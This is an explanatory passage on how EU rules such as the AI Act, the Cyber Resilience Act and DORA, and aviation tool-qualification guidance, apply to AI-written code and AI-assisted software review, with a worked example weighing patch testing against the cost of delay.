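The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sets heavy duties for AI that it classes as high-risk, including AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers will have to manage risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. The EU has deferred these duties to December 2027.

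The term "safety component" is narrower than it may sound. The Act's preamble gives as examples systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres, and it excludes components that serve only cybersecurity. An AI system that decides when to set off a datacentre's sprinklers would therefore probably count, but an agent that restarts the datacentre's servers might not. Its failure could cut off millions of users, but it might count only if that failure could also endanger people or property.

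The Act probably doesn't cover ordinary software just because an AI wrote it. It defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The bank's new code makes no such inference, because it only applies a fixed rule that holds the transfer after a two-second wait.

Software probably does not become an AI system under the Act just because a model defined some of its rules. A lawyer could argue that it does, because the preamble specifically excludes programs with rules defined only by people. But that reading would also make a pocket calculator an AI system if a model had written its code, which legislators are unlikely to have intended. The coding assistant is itself an AI system, but writing software is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

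From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of most digital products sold in the EU to design them securely and deal with vulnerabilities, whether people or AI wrote the code. The Act concerns security, so it may not cover other errors, such as a payment function that loses a cent.

### The cost of waiting

Drone developers complained to the Forum for Aeronautical Software that tool qualification limits which tools they can use and holds back innovation. The Forum replied that the process is less daunting than it looks, since many tools need no qualification and most of the rest need only TQL-5. This reply is more convincing for a conventional testing tool than for an AI reviewer that changes every few months.

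Delay also leaves users exposed to a known fault while engineers check the repair. Suppose a security flaw has a 0.1% chance each day of causing a $10 million loss, so each day of waiting costs $10,000 on average. A hurried patch has a 1% chance of causing an equally expensive outage, and proper testing would reduce that to 0.2%, saving $80,000 on average. Testing is then worthwhile if it takes less than eight days. If attackers start to exploit the flaw and the daily risk rises to 2%, waiting costs $200,000 a day, and testing must take less than about ten hours to be worthwhile. These figures are invented, but they show why a fixed waiting period would be wrong for many patches.

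Some evidence supports the critics. DORA's 2019 survey found no sign that more formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. Strict rules can also lead people to hide what they do. Bhave and colleagues argue that a ban on AI tools would lead people to use them secretly, so nobody could record or review that use.

Much of the delay, however, comes from how firms apply the rules. The detailed rules under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act allow emergency changes if firms have safeguards and assess the changes afterwards. The FCA's 2019 figures, though probably incomplete, show no sign that emergency changes fail more often than others. Better automated tests can also reduce the delay without making checks less thorough.

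Under EASA's guidance on modifying approved software, engineers first carry out a change impact analysis, which identifies what the change could affect and what they need to verify again. They therefore do not have to repeat every test after each repair. This saves a great deal of work, but if the analysis leaves something out, the tests probably will too. An AI model could help engineers find connections that they would have missed, but if they relied on its list to decide what not to test, the model itself would need qualification as a tool.
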